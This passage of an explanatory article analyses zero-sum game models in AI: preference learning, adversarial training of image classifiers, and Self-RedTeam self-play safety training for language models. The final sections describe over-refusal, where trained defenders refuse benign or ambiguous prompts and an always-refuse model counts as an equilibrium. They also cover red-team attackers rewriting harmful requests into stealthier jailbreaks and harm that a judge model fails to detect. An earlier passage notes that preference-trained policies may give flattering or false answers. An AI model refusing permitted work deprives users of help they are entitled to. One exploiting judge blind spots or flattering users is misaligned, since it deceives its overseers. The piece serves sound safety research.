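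Many mixed-motive games fail even this looser test. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that if a two-player game with finitely many actions is equivalent to a zero-sum game and has finitely many equilibria, it has only one. The stag hunt fails because it has three, counting the one in which both hunters randomise. A symmetric game with two actions passes only if switching from one action to the other gains a player the same amount whichever action the opponent takes. The prisoner's dilemma therefore fails if a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, because defecting then gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

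### Splitting a game into common and competitive parts

Any two-player game contains a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. If A and B are the two players' payoff matrices, then

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

The common part gives both players the average of their payoffs. The competitive part gives each player half of its lead over the other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that this split is unique. For the prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5, it looks like this:

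| Outcome | Payoffs | Common part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common part, cooperating is better by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. In the competitive part, defecting is better by 2.5 in both cases, which is enough to make defection the best choice in the whole game. Someone who modelled only the competitive part would correctly predict that both players defect. But that part gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same payoff, 0, so the model would show no loss when both players' payoffs drop from 3 to 1. Doubling the competitive part gives the reward from the previous section, which is an agent's own score minus its opponent's.

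Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should do if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 in total. The common part is highest under this arrangement, at $340 each. The competitive part is worth $100 to the first vendor, so the solution gives the first vendor $340 + $100 = $440 and the second $340 − $100 = $240. To reach these amounts, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the second $160.

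Agents can reach a bad outcome even when the common part of their payoffs is large. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the Traveler's Dilemma to show nearly aligned agents ruining a shared service. In this game, the common part is the quality of the service plus 2, and it ranges from 2 to 9. The competitive part never gives either agent more than 2, but it is enough to drive quality to zero in the only equilibrium.

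The split also depends on the units. If an attacker gains $2 for every $1 a defender loses, their interests are completely opposed, but the formula still produces a common part unless someone rescales the payoffs first. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) also criticises the split for mixing payoffs that affect a player's choices with payoffs that don't, such as the 3 points a prisoner gets when the other cooperates. The split is most informative when both players' payoffs are in the same units, such as money, and the total matters to somebody.

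### Real opponents and invented ones

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found that few were close to constant-sum. Random payoffs are a poor guide to how often real conflicts are zero-sum, but the result suggests that a developer should have a specific reason for assuming that players' payoffs are opposed.

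A zero-sum game is a sound model of chess and Go because the opponent is a real player who wants to win, and the rules make one side's win the other's loss. In other problems, the adversary is only a device for computing a worst case. For example, a developer who wants a classifier to withstand small changes to an image can search for the change that causes the largest error, whether or not anyone is sending such images. The developer defined the search to maximise the classifier's error, so any mistake lies in the choice of error measure or permitted changes, not in the adversary's objective.

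Some methods for training language models on human preferences also use an invented opponent. In the usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that gives each answer a single score, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Single scores cannot represent a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the scores with a preference model that estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another.

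Two policies, or ways of choosing answers, play a game in which each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer beats the other's. Munos and colleagues assume that if people prefer y to y′ with probability P, they prefer y′ to y with probability 1 − P. The payoffs therefore add to 1, and the minimax theorem applies. The game is the same for both sides, so its value is one half, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, as judged by the preference model.

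When two policies compete to give the preferred answer, the equilibrium policy can differ from the one that maximises a learned reward. Suppose 32% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 34% prefer 1 to 3, and 34% prefer 3 to 2, with each group indifferent about the other comparisons. A reward model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises reward always gives answer 1. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1 and 2 each 34% of the time and answer 3 32% of the time. If the first group became slightly larger than the other two, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to answer 2, while the equilibrium policy would barely change.

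The opponent in this training is a mixture of the model's own policies. One of Munos and colleagues' algorithms mixes the current policy with the initial one, and another uses a moving average of past parameters. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to image generators, with a second policy that "plays the adversary". The zero-sum assumption is fairly harmless here because developers release only one policy, so there is no second agent for it to cooperate with. But the people who read the answers are not players, and their interests enter only through the preference model. If that model favours flattering or false answers, an equilibrium policy may produce such answers.

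The designer also has to decide how to turn preference probabilities into payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study which payoffs give the equilibrium desirable properties, such as choosing an answer that beats every other answer head to head. They also prove that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into payoffs can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target policy. Making the game zero-sum therefore makes it easier to solve, but the designer may still be unable to get the solution they want.

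### Reaching equilibrium and staying in the same game

Even when the players' payoffs are opposed, a zero-sum model is of little use if training stops far from equilibrium. The minimax theorem covers players who can randomise over finitely many actions. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that the theorem can fail when players instead tune continuous quantities, such as the parameters of a neural network, unless the payoffs have the right curvature. A player can then do better by moving second than by moving first, as in the guarding game without randomisation, and training has no single value to approach.

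Preference learning has firmer results in small cases. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that penalising each policy for moving away from a reference policy gives the preference game a unique equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that, if a table can list every answer's probability separately, the latest policy from their main algorithm converges to this equilibrium without averaging over past policies. Language models have far too many possible answers for such a table, and Munos and colleagues offer experiments on text summarisation as evidence for their neural-network version.

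The payoffs must also stay the same after training. A chess program trained to win has the same payoffs in a tournament. If a school uses it to teach beginners, the rules of chess stay the same, but the program and the pupil now both do well when the pupil improves. A program that wins as quickly as possible may be a useless teacher even though it plays excellent chess.

### The case for maximin

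The best argument for the zero-sum model applies whether or not the other player is hostile. A developer can calculate a maximin strategy from the agent's own payoffs alone, and this strategy guarantees the agent a minimum payoff whatever the other player wants, even if someone replaces that player with a new version. This is attractive when a developer controls only one of the agents and knows little about the rest. The developer must still correctly specify the agent's own payoffs and the other player's possible actions.

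An agent that insists on a guaranteed payoff passes up the gains from cooperation. In the stag hunt, a hunter who does this gets 3 from hares and forgoes the 4 from a shared stag. Hunting stag would bring 3.6 on average even with a partner who hunts stag only nine times out of ten. In a single hunt, a hunter who goes for the stag with a probability of one in ten lowers its worst-case average payoff from 3 to 2.7 and gains at most 0.1.

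Repetition improves these terms, because an agent can risk a little, see whether its partner reciprocates, and then risk what it has gained. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, build an algorithm called ARCTIC on this idea. They call a strategy safe if it guarantees the maximin payoff on average, and ε-safe if it can fall short by at most ε. ARCTIC tracks its "risk capital", the amount it is allowed to lose, and plays a best response to a mixture of two opponent models, an adversary and a partner that rewards cooperation. With no capital, it puts all the weight on the adversary, and as capital grows, it shifts weight to the partner. After each round, it adds whatever it earned above the maximin payoff to its capital, or subtracts the shortfall.

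Roman and colleagues prove that some trade-off between safety and cooperation is unavoidable, but that it matters less over a long interaction. If a partner reciprocates, an agent's gains from early cooperation let it risk cooperating more later. If the agent gains as much from reciprocated cooperation as it loses from unreciprocated cooperation, its probability of cooperating can grow by a factor of about 1.6 per round. At that rate, an agent that starts by cooperating 1% of the time could cooperate fully after about ten rounds.

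They tested neural-network agents in 100 rounds of a stag hunt with payoffs between 0 and 1. Catching a stag together paid 1 per round, and the maximin strategy guaranteed 0.25, or 25 in total. The scores below are those of the agent named in each row:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With an ordinary learner | With an agent trained to be an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 99.53 | 99.53 | 0.13 |
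| ARCTIC, starting capital 0 | 27.02 | 94.31 | 24.85 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 1 | 73.36 | 95.19 | 24.60 |

Two ARCTIC agents with no starting capital barely beat the guarantee, since each waited for the other to take the first risk. A starting capital of 1 nearly tripled their score when they played each other and lowered their score against the adversary by only 0.25. The benefit was smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where the same change raised an agent's score with a copy of itself from 34.12 to 45.35 (full cooperation scores 75) and lowered its score against the adversary from 24.82 to 24.64.

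These games are very small, and ARCTIC requires both the maximin payoff and a specification of which actions count as cooperative, either of which may be hard to determine in a realistic environment. Roman and colleagues also note that their guarantee doesn't protect an agent from a greedy partner. ARCTIC would allow an opponent to take nearly all the gains from cooperation as long as ARCTIC's own payoff stayed above the floor.

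### Three or more players

The zero-sum condition places almost no restriction on games with more than two players. For example, a prisoner's dilemma becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the prisoners' payoffs. If the prisoners get 3 each when both cooperate, 1 each when both defect, and 5 and 0 when only one defects, the third player gets −6, −2 and −5 respectively. The prisoners have the same reasons to defect as before, but every outcome is now Pareto-efficient, because any increase in the prisoners' total payoff lowers the third player's. *On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) uses a similar construction to turn any general-sum game with n players into a zero-sum game with n + 1.

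Three-player zero-sum games also lose the computational advantage, because they can be as hard to solve as general-sum games. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves a version of this for games that move between states. It converts any two-player general-sum game in which the players take turns into a three-player zero-sum game, so a fast general method for finding a certain kind of equilibrium in the three-player games would also solve the two-player ones.

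A third player makes alliances possible, a point *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) credits to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Two players can both gain at the third's expense, like the colluding sellers in the previous section. Forming the alliance may be a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues define an "alliance dilemma" as a social dilemma that arises between two players once the others' strategies are fixed. They generated 1,000 random three-player zero-sum games, in which each player had two actions and the rules were the same for everyone, and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of them.

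One of Hughes and colleagues' examples, called Matching, pays each player 1/3 if all three choose the same action. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. Suppose the first player never changes its action. The other two would do best to form an alliance and both choose the opposite action, but if only one of them does so, that one gets nothing. In the experiments, learners that didn't start out in this alliance made the safe choice, like the cautious hunters. They copied the first player and got 1/3 each.

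The maximin guarantee still exists in Matching, but it is weak. If the other two players have agreed on an action, a player who chooses at random gets 1/6 on average, which is half of an equal share, and no strategy guarantees more. In a two-player zero-sum game with the same rules for both sides, the guarantee is always an equal share.

Hughes and colleagues found the same problem in a longer game. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must give one of its chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins, and players who tie share the prize. Two players who swap chips can share first place and shut out the third, but each would do better still by receiving chips and giving none back. Three agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning soon threw away all their chips and tied. When the experimenters replaced one agent with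 a program that copied whatever a second agent did, the second agent learned to give, and the two shared the prize.

The agents could also form alliances when Hughes and colleagues let them sign binding contracts. Two agents with contracts consistently shut out a third without them, and when all three had contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair. Contracts backed only by a penalty for breaking them also worked, but the experimenters had to force the agents to sign some at random during training. Otherwise the agents played badly and broke their promises early in training, and learned that it was safest never to sign anything.

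## Is adversarial training of image classifiers really zero-sum?

Changes too small for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers usually describe adversarial training against such changes as a zero-sum game between the model and an attacker. The game in the standard algorithm is zero-sum, but its payoff is a surrogate loss used in place of classification errors, and the attacker can increase this loss without causing an error.

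### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the set of model parameters. The attacker adds a change δ from an allowed set S. Typically, S allows each pixel to change by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. L is the model's loss on the altered image, and E averages over images. The attacker maximises the same quantity the model minimises, so the game is zero-sum.

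Each training step starts with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm computes how the loss would change with each pixel, then moves every pixel a little, say 2 levels, in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has moved more than 8 levels from its original value, the algorithm pulls it back to that limit. After about ten rounds of this, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered image, then repeats the process with new images.

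Mądry and colleagues pointed out that if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can fool the model. Their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of attacked handwritten digits and 46% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *S2O* (2026) still uses the min-max objective and says adversarial training is widely considered one of the most effective defences.

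### A higher loss without an error

Developers want to reduce classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Because the error jumps between these values, it gives gradient methods no direction to follow. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

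Cross-entropy works well as a loss to minimise because any value below ln 2, or about 0.69, means that the model picked the correct label. If it picks a wrong label, the correct one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2.

When there are three or more labels, a high cross-entropy loss does not always mean that the classifier has made an error. With ten labels, it can choose the correct one while giving it a probability just above one tenth, for a loss of almost 2.3. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can therefore miss a change to the image that causes an error.

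They give an example with three labels. The input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the model scores the labels −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), label 1 is correct, and the attacker can move the input by a distance of up to 0.8. Converting the scores to probabilities gives:

| Change to the input | Label 1 (correct) | Label 2 | Label 3 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
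| (0, 0.8) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The change (0, 0.8) produces the highest loss available, but the model still predicts label 1, which is correct. The change in the third row produces a lower loss, but the model wrongly predicts label 3. The attacker who maximises the loss takes as much probability as possible from the correct label and splits it between the two wrong ones, so neither overtakes the correct label.

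Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that using a surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness. If the highest loss that any allowed change can produce is below 0.69, no allowed change can cause an error. Above that threshold, a lower worst-case loss need not mean fewer errors. PGD may also fail to find the highest loss, so even a low loss under PGD doesn't prove that the model is robust.

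Later work confirms that worst-case loss and worst-case error can disagree badly. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a loss always ranks models in the same order as worst-case error only if, for each label, it has one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones. Cross-entropy fails this condition because it also depends on the model's confidence. For attacks of any size, they construct cases in which a model that no attack can fool has a higher worst-case loss than one that attacks nearly always fool. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two measures rank in opposite orders.

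Constructed cases, however, can exaggerate the practical danger. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes a result by Frank for two-label problems. If the data are spread continuously and the most robust classifier is essentially unique, driving the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also minimises the worst-case error. The result assumes a learner that can represent any function and fully minimises the loss, which real training does not do.

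### Giving the attacker its own objective

Robey and colleagues propose a two-level problem in which the attacker and the model have different objectives:

- The attacker looks for the change that maximises the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means an error.
- The model minimises cross-entropy on the image that the attacker returns.

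Maximising the margin provably finds an error whenever an allowed change can cause one. In the example above, the change (0, 0.8) has a margin of −0.2 and the change (0.57, 0.57) has a margin of 0.13, so an attacker that maximises the margin picks the second.

Their attack, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong label and keeps the change with the largest margin. The proof assumes that the searches find the true maximum, which gradient methods can't guarantee for a neural network. Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models available and compared it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a widely accepted test of robustness. BETA's estimates of the models' accuracy under attack were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and BETA took about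 a fifth of the time. But people who test robustness had already stopped relying on cross-entropy alone, and one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which also targets wrong labels separately, matched or slightly beat BETA on every model.

Results from Le and colleagues show how much the attacker's objective can matter. They attacked one network for each of three image collections and measured the share of images that it still classified correctly:

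| Images | Attack maximising cross-entropy | Attack using the margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 58.4% | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 33.6% | 27.9% | 27.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 29.4% | 25.7% | 25.3% |

The networks looked 2 to 6 points more robust under the cross-entropy attack than under the margin attack. The two attacks also use different search methods, so their different objectives may not explain the whole gap.

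Separate objectives do not solve every problem with surrogates. With two labels, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin rises, so both attackers choose the same change and the new method is the same as the old one. The ranking failures that Le and colleagues describe can occur with two labels, so they can also occur with the new method.

### Does the mismatch cause robust overfitting?

In robust overfitting, a model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while it gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Robey and colleagues blame the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with each method and compared the best version saved during training with the last one:

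| Training method | Version | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under 40-step PGD | Under APGD, a refined PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best | 83.7% | 45.9% | 44.4% |
| Standard | Last | 83.2% | 39.5% | 42.6% |
| Separate objectives | Best | 85.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Separate objectives | Last | 85.3% | 45.0% | 44.1% |

The new method avoided the late decline, but its best version was no more robust than the best version from standard training. A developer who saves the best version during training would gain little robustness by switching to the new method, and would need much more computation because it runs nine searches for each CIFAR-10 image instead of one.

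These results show that the new method prevents robust overfitting in this experiment, but not what causes the overfitting. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. Developers usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the model's updates, partway through training. Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting began whenever they made this cut and did not occur otherwise. They argue that smaller updates let the model memorise patterns the attacker planted in the training images, which creates new weaknesses on other images. Cutting the learning rate less sharply, or strengthening the attacker, greatly reduced the problem even though the attacker still maximised cross-entropy. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

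The question is still open. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several competing explanations, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly reduce.

Separate objectives have had some further success. In experiments in *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025), two-level methods generally beat both standard adversarial training and TRADES, a well-known variant. But developers can also keep a single objective and choose a better surrogate loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) designs losses with a proven link to worst-case error and reports that they outperform TRADES, with substantially better accuracy on unaltered images.

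### A zero-sum game that training fails to solve

Adversarial training can also fail when the payoffs are exactly opposed. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a simple model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Each feature averages μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, and the features are independent within a class. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. The classifier's loss penalises large weights and predictions that are wrong or barely correct, and the attacker's payoff equals this loss.

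A feature is non-robust if μ is no larger than ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse the feature's average relation to the label. Balcan and colleagues treat adversarial training as alternating best responses. The attacker chooses the worst shift for the current model, and the model then retrains fully on the shifted data.

Suppose a feature has an average of μ = 0.01 in class +1, and the attacker can shift it by ε = 0.02. A model trained on the original data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker shifts it against the label, which lowers the average to −0.01, and the retrained model gives it a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shift, which raises the average to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Each side responds correctly to the other's last move, so the weight keeps changing sign, much as the players in the guarding game keep moving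 between sites. Balcan and colleagues prove that training never settles if there are enough features of this kind and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly μ, so that its average is zero in both classes and it no longer helps classification. The model gives these features zero weight, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting them differently. Every equilibrium has this classifier. But alternating best responses would not stay at the equilibrium even if training started there, because the attacker in this procedure leaves features with zero weight alone, which would make them useful to the model again.

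Training can reach the robust classifier by minimising the model's loss against the attacker's best reply instead of the attacker's last move. In this linear game, a formula gives the best reply, so training can minimise that loss directly. Balcan and colleagues compared this direct method with alternating training on artificial data with one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time and many weak, non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. The direct method achieved 70% on both.

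This is weaker evidence against ordinary adversarial training than it may seem. Developers usually update the neural network by one small step after each attack instead of retraining it fully. This is closer to the direct method because each step aims to reduce the loss after the attacker's best reply. In a test by Balcan and colleagues on handwritten digits, alternating training and the direct method were about equally robust when the model took one step per attack. With two more steps per attack, alternating training lost almost 20 points of accuracy under attack.

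Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that adversarial training with small steps can make a network more robust. They model images as a few patches with strong features and many with weak features, and the attacker can hide only the weak ones. A two-layer network learns mostly the weak features in ordinary training, but adversarial training strengthens its learning of the strong features and suppresses the weak ones. Their attacker lowers the correct label's score while the model minimises cross-entropy, so the objectives differ here too.

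### Two meanings of "non-zero-sum"

When Robey and colleagues call adversarial training "non-zero-sum", they mean that the algorithm should give its two players different objectives, not that the attacker and the model could benefit from cooperating. They are trying to solve a zero-sum game over classification errors, in which every error is a win for the attacker and a loss for the model.

The three-label example shows how the two meanings can differ. If the attacker switches from the change (0, 0.8) to (0.57, 0.57), the margin rises from −0.2 to 0.13, as the attacker wants, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.92, which improves the model's objective. Both players are better off by these measures, but the model now gives the wrong label. The model's apparent gain comes entirely from the surrogate loss, so this is not cooperation.

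A real attacker and defender may still share a small interest. If altering an image takes effort, the attacker is better off skipping an attack that would fail, and the defender loses nothing. But that effort depends only on the attacker's own choice, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game and has the same equilibria.

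## What does the zero-sum safety guarantee for language models prove?

Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, which only had to pick the right label, a language model also has to decide whether to answer, and a harmful answer can take many forms. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat safety training as a zero-sum game between an attacker that writes prompts and a defender that answers them. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because a model that refuses every request also satisfies it.

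### How Self-RedTeam works

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. One language model plays both roles, and each round of training has five steps:

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt. It may be harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, or benign, such as a request for a program that reads public ones.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a stealthier request with the same intent, and a benign seed should become a request that looks suspicious but is still innocent.
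3. The defender answers the rewritten prompt. Each role reasons in private before writing, and neither sees the other's reasoning.
4. A separate model called WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's single set of weights, using the rewards of both roles.

The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the exact negative of these rewards. Two smaller rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles receive the first for keeping to the required format, and the attacker receives the second for keeping a harmful seed harmful or a benign seed benign.

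Half the seeds are benign, so the defender cannot succeed by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. In the full version of the method, the model also trains on ordinary requests paired with answers it wrote before training, which helps it stay good at conversation.

### The theorem

For the proof, Liu and colleagues simplify the payoffs. The defender receives −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, depending on its quality. A refusal earns 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's.

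Theorem 1 is that in any Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

- A defender that always refuses gets 0 against any attacker. The equilibrium defender must therefore get at least 0, or it would gain by switching to refusal.
- Suppose the equilibrium defender answered some prompt unsafely. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, or it would gain by switching, so the defender must be getting −1.
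- The defender cannot get both −1 and at least 0, so no such prompt exists.

The theorem is the minimax guarantee applied to safety, since the value of the game is at least 0 and only unsafe answers score below 0. It also covers prompts that the attacker never sends in equilibrium, because the attacker could switch to them.

### How close training came

Liu and colleagues used Self-RedTeam to train several open models that already had standard safety training. The table gives percentages before and after Self-RedTeam. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of harmful prompts, here disguised to get past a model's safeguards. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model.

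| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87 → 54 | 27 → 18 | 87 → 89 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 → 49 | 28 → 16 | 95 → 96 | 33 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74 → 37 | 13 → 6 | 96 → 96 | 37 → 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 → 21 | 26 → 14 | 92 → 95 | 25 → 21 |

These improvements are large, and the models lost little usefulness, though the Llama model got somewhat worse at conversation. But no attack would succeed against a defender at equilibrium. Training also lowered the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation, only from 76% to 66% against the 14B model and from 88% to 80% against the 7B model.

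Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. They are somewhat encouraged that nearly 100% of the defender's answers during training were eventually harmless. But the WildJailbreak results suggest that many successful attacks still existed and the attacker in training was no longer finding them.

Letting the attacker adapt during training did help. Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts, with the same supplementary training on ordinary requests. At 14B, attack success on WildJailbreak was 51% against the fixed-prompt defender and 37% against Self-RedTeam. At 7B the figures were 57% and 49%, but on HarmBench both defenders had an attack success rate of 16%. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became repetitive, and 86% of its attacks relied mainly on wrapping the request in a detailed story.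 In self-play, no single tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacker's prompts. These results are good evidence for letting both sides adapt, but that evidence doesn't depend on the theorem.

### What the proof takes for granted

In the theorem, "safe" means that the judge gives the answer a score of at least 0. If the judge fails to detect some kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, and a defender at equilibrium may give such answers without penalty.

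Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains came from fooling WildGuard. They trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scored it with WildGuard. It beat the model trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. Attack success also fell when other judges scored the answers to automated attacks. The gains are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one judge, though these checks cannot detect harm that all the judges miss.

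The extra rewards for format and faithful rewriting create a separate problem for the proof, which assumes that the attacker would switch to any prompt that draws an unsafe answer. If the attacker would lose more reward by breaking the format or changing the seed's intent than it would gain from the unsafe answer, it won't switch to that prompt, and the defender can remain vulnerable to it in equilibrium.

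In an appendix, Liu and colleagues deal with this by treating the extra rewards as rules about which strategies the players may use. The theorem's guarantee to the defender then covers only attackers that follow the rules. Training uses penalties instead of strict rules, but Liu and colleagues argue that large enough penalties have nearly the same effect.

They add that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the game with rules, which is not quite right. One rule forbids the defender to refuse benign prompts, which excludes the always-refusing defender that the proof uses for comparison. One can repair the proof by comparing the equilibrium defender with one that refuses harmful prompts and helps safely with benign ones, but this assumes that the rules permit such a defender and that it has a safe answer to every benign prompt.

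### A defender that refuses everything

Suppose there are only two prompts, one harmful and one benign, and the defender can either refuse or help. Helping with the harmful prompt pays the defender −1, helping with the benign one pays 1, and refusing pays 0. The defender has four pure strategies:

| Defender's strategy | Payoff on the harmful prompt | Payoff on the benign prompt | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
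| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse the harmful prompt, help with the benign one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always help | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Help with the harmful prompt, refuse the benign one | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The value of the game is 0, and the first two strategies both guarantee it. The attacker's only optimal strategy is to send the harmful prompt every time, because a benign prompt would give the defender a chance to earn 1. A defender that always refuses cannot gain by changing its strategy against this attacker, since it never sees the benign prompt. The attacker cannot gain by sending the benign prompt, since the defender would refuse that too. Always refusing is therefore an equilibrium strategy, as is answering perfectly.

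*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the general game. It describes equilibria ranging from a defender that always refuses to an "oracle" that gives the best safe answer to every prompt. When some prompts have no safe answer that scores higher than a refusal, an attacker that sends only those prompts gives the defender no reason to be useful on the rest. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in a zero-sum game, so the attacker does just as well against either defender, and the value of the game can't be used to tell a useful model from a useless one.

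Self-RedTeam's actual rewards are different, because they penalise refusing a benign prompt. Suppose the reward for harmlessness and the reward for a correct decision to refuse or help are both worth 1. The payoffs become:

| | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | 2 | −2 |
| **Benign prompt** | 0 | 2 |

A perfect defender now gets 2 on either prompt, so the value of the game is 2. A defender that always refuses can get as little as 0 and is no longer in equilibrium. In this version of the game, the penalty fully resolves the objection for any positive values of the two rewards. This does not depend on the attacker choosing to send benign prompts, because half the seeds are benign.

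The answer is less complete for a model that cannot always tell harmful prompts from benign ones. If the defender assigns probability s to a prompt being harmful, then with the payoffs above, refusing earns 2s on average and helping earns 2 − 4s. The defender should therefore refuse whenever s is above one third, even if the prompt is probably benign. The attacker also earns rewards for writing benign prompts that look harmful, so the defender will often face ambiguous prompts.

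Over-refusal occurred in the experiments. When Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model by self-play without private reasoning, the share of suspicious-looking benign prompts that it answered fell from 98% to 53%. With private reasoning and the supplementary training, it answered 94%. Both runs included the penalty, so the penalty alone was not enough to keep the model useful.

The problem is more direct in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, which trains only on harmful goals and rewards the defender most for refusing, so always refusing is a best response to every attacker. On a test of over-refusal, the trained models refused 24% to 25% of safe queries, compared with 28% to 36% for the other defences in the comparison. The game's payoffs do not explain why the trained models answered the rest of the safe queries.

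### Safe only on average?

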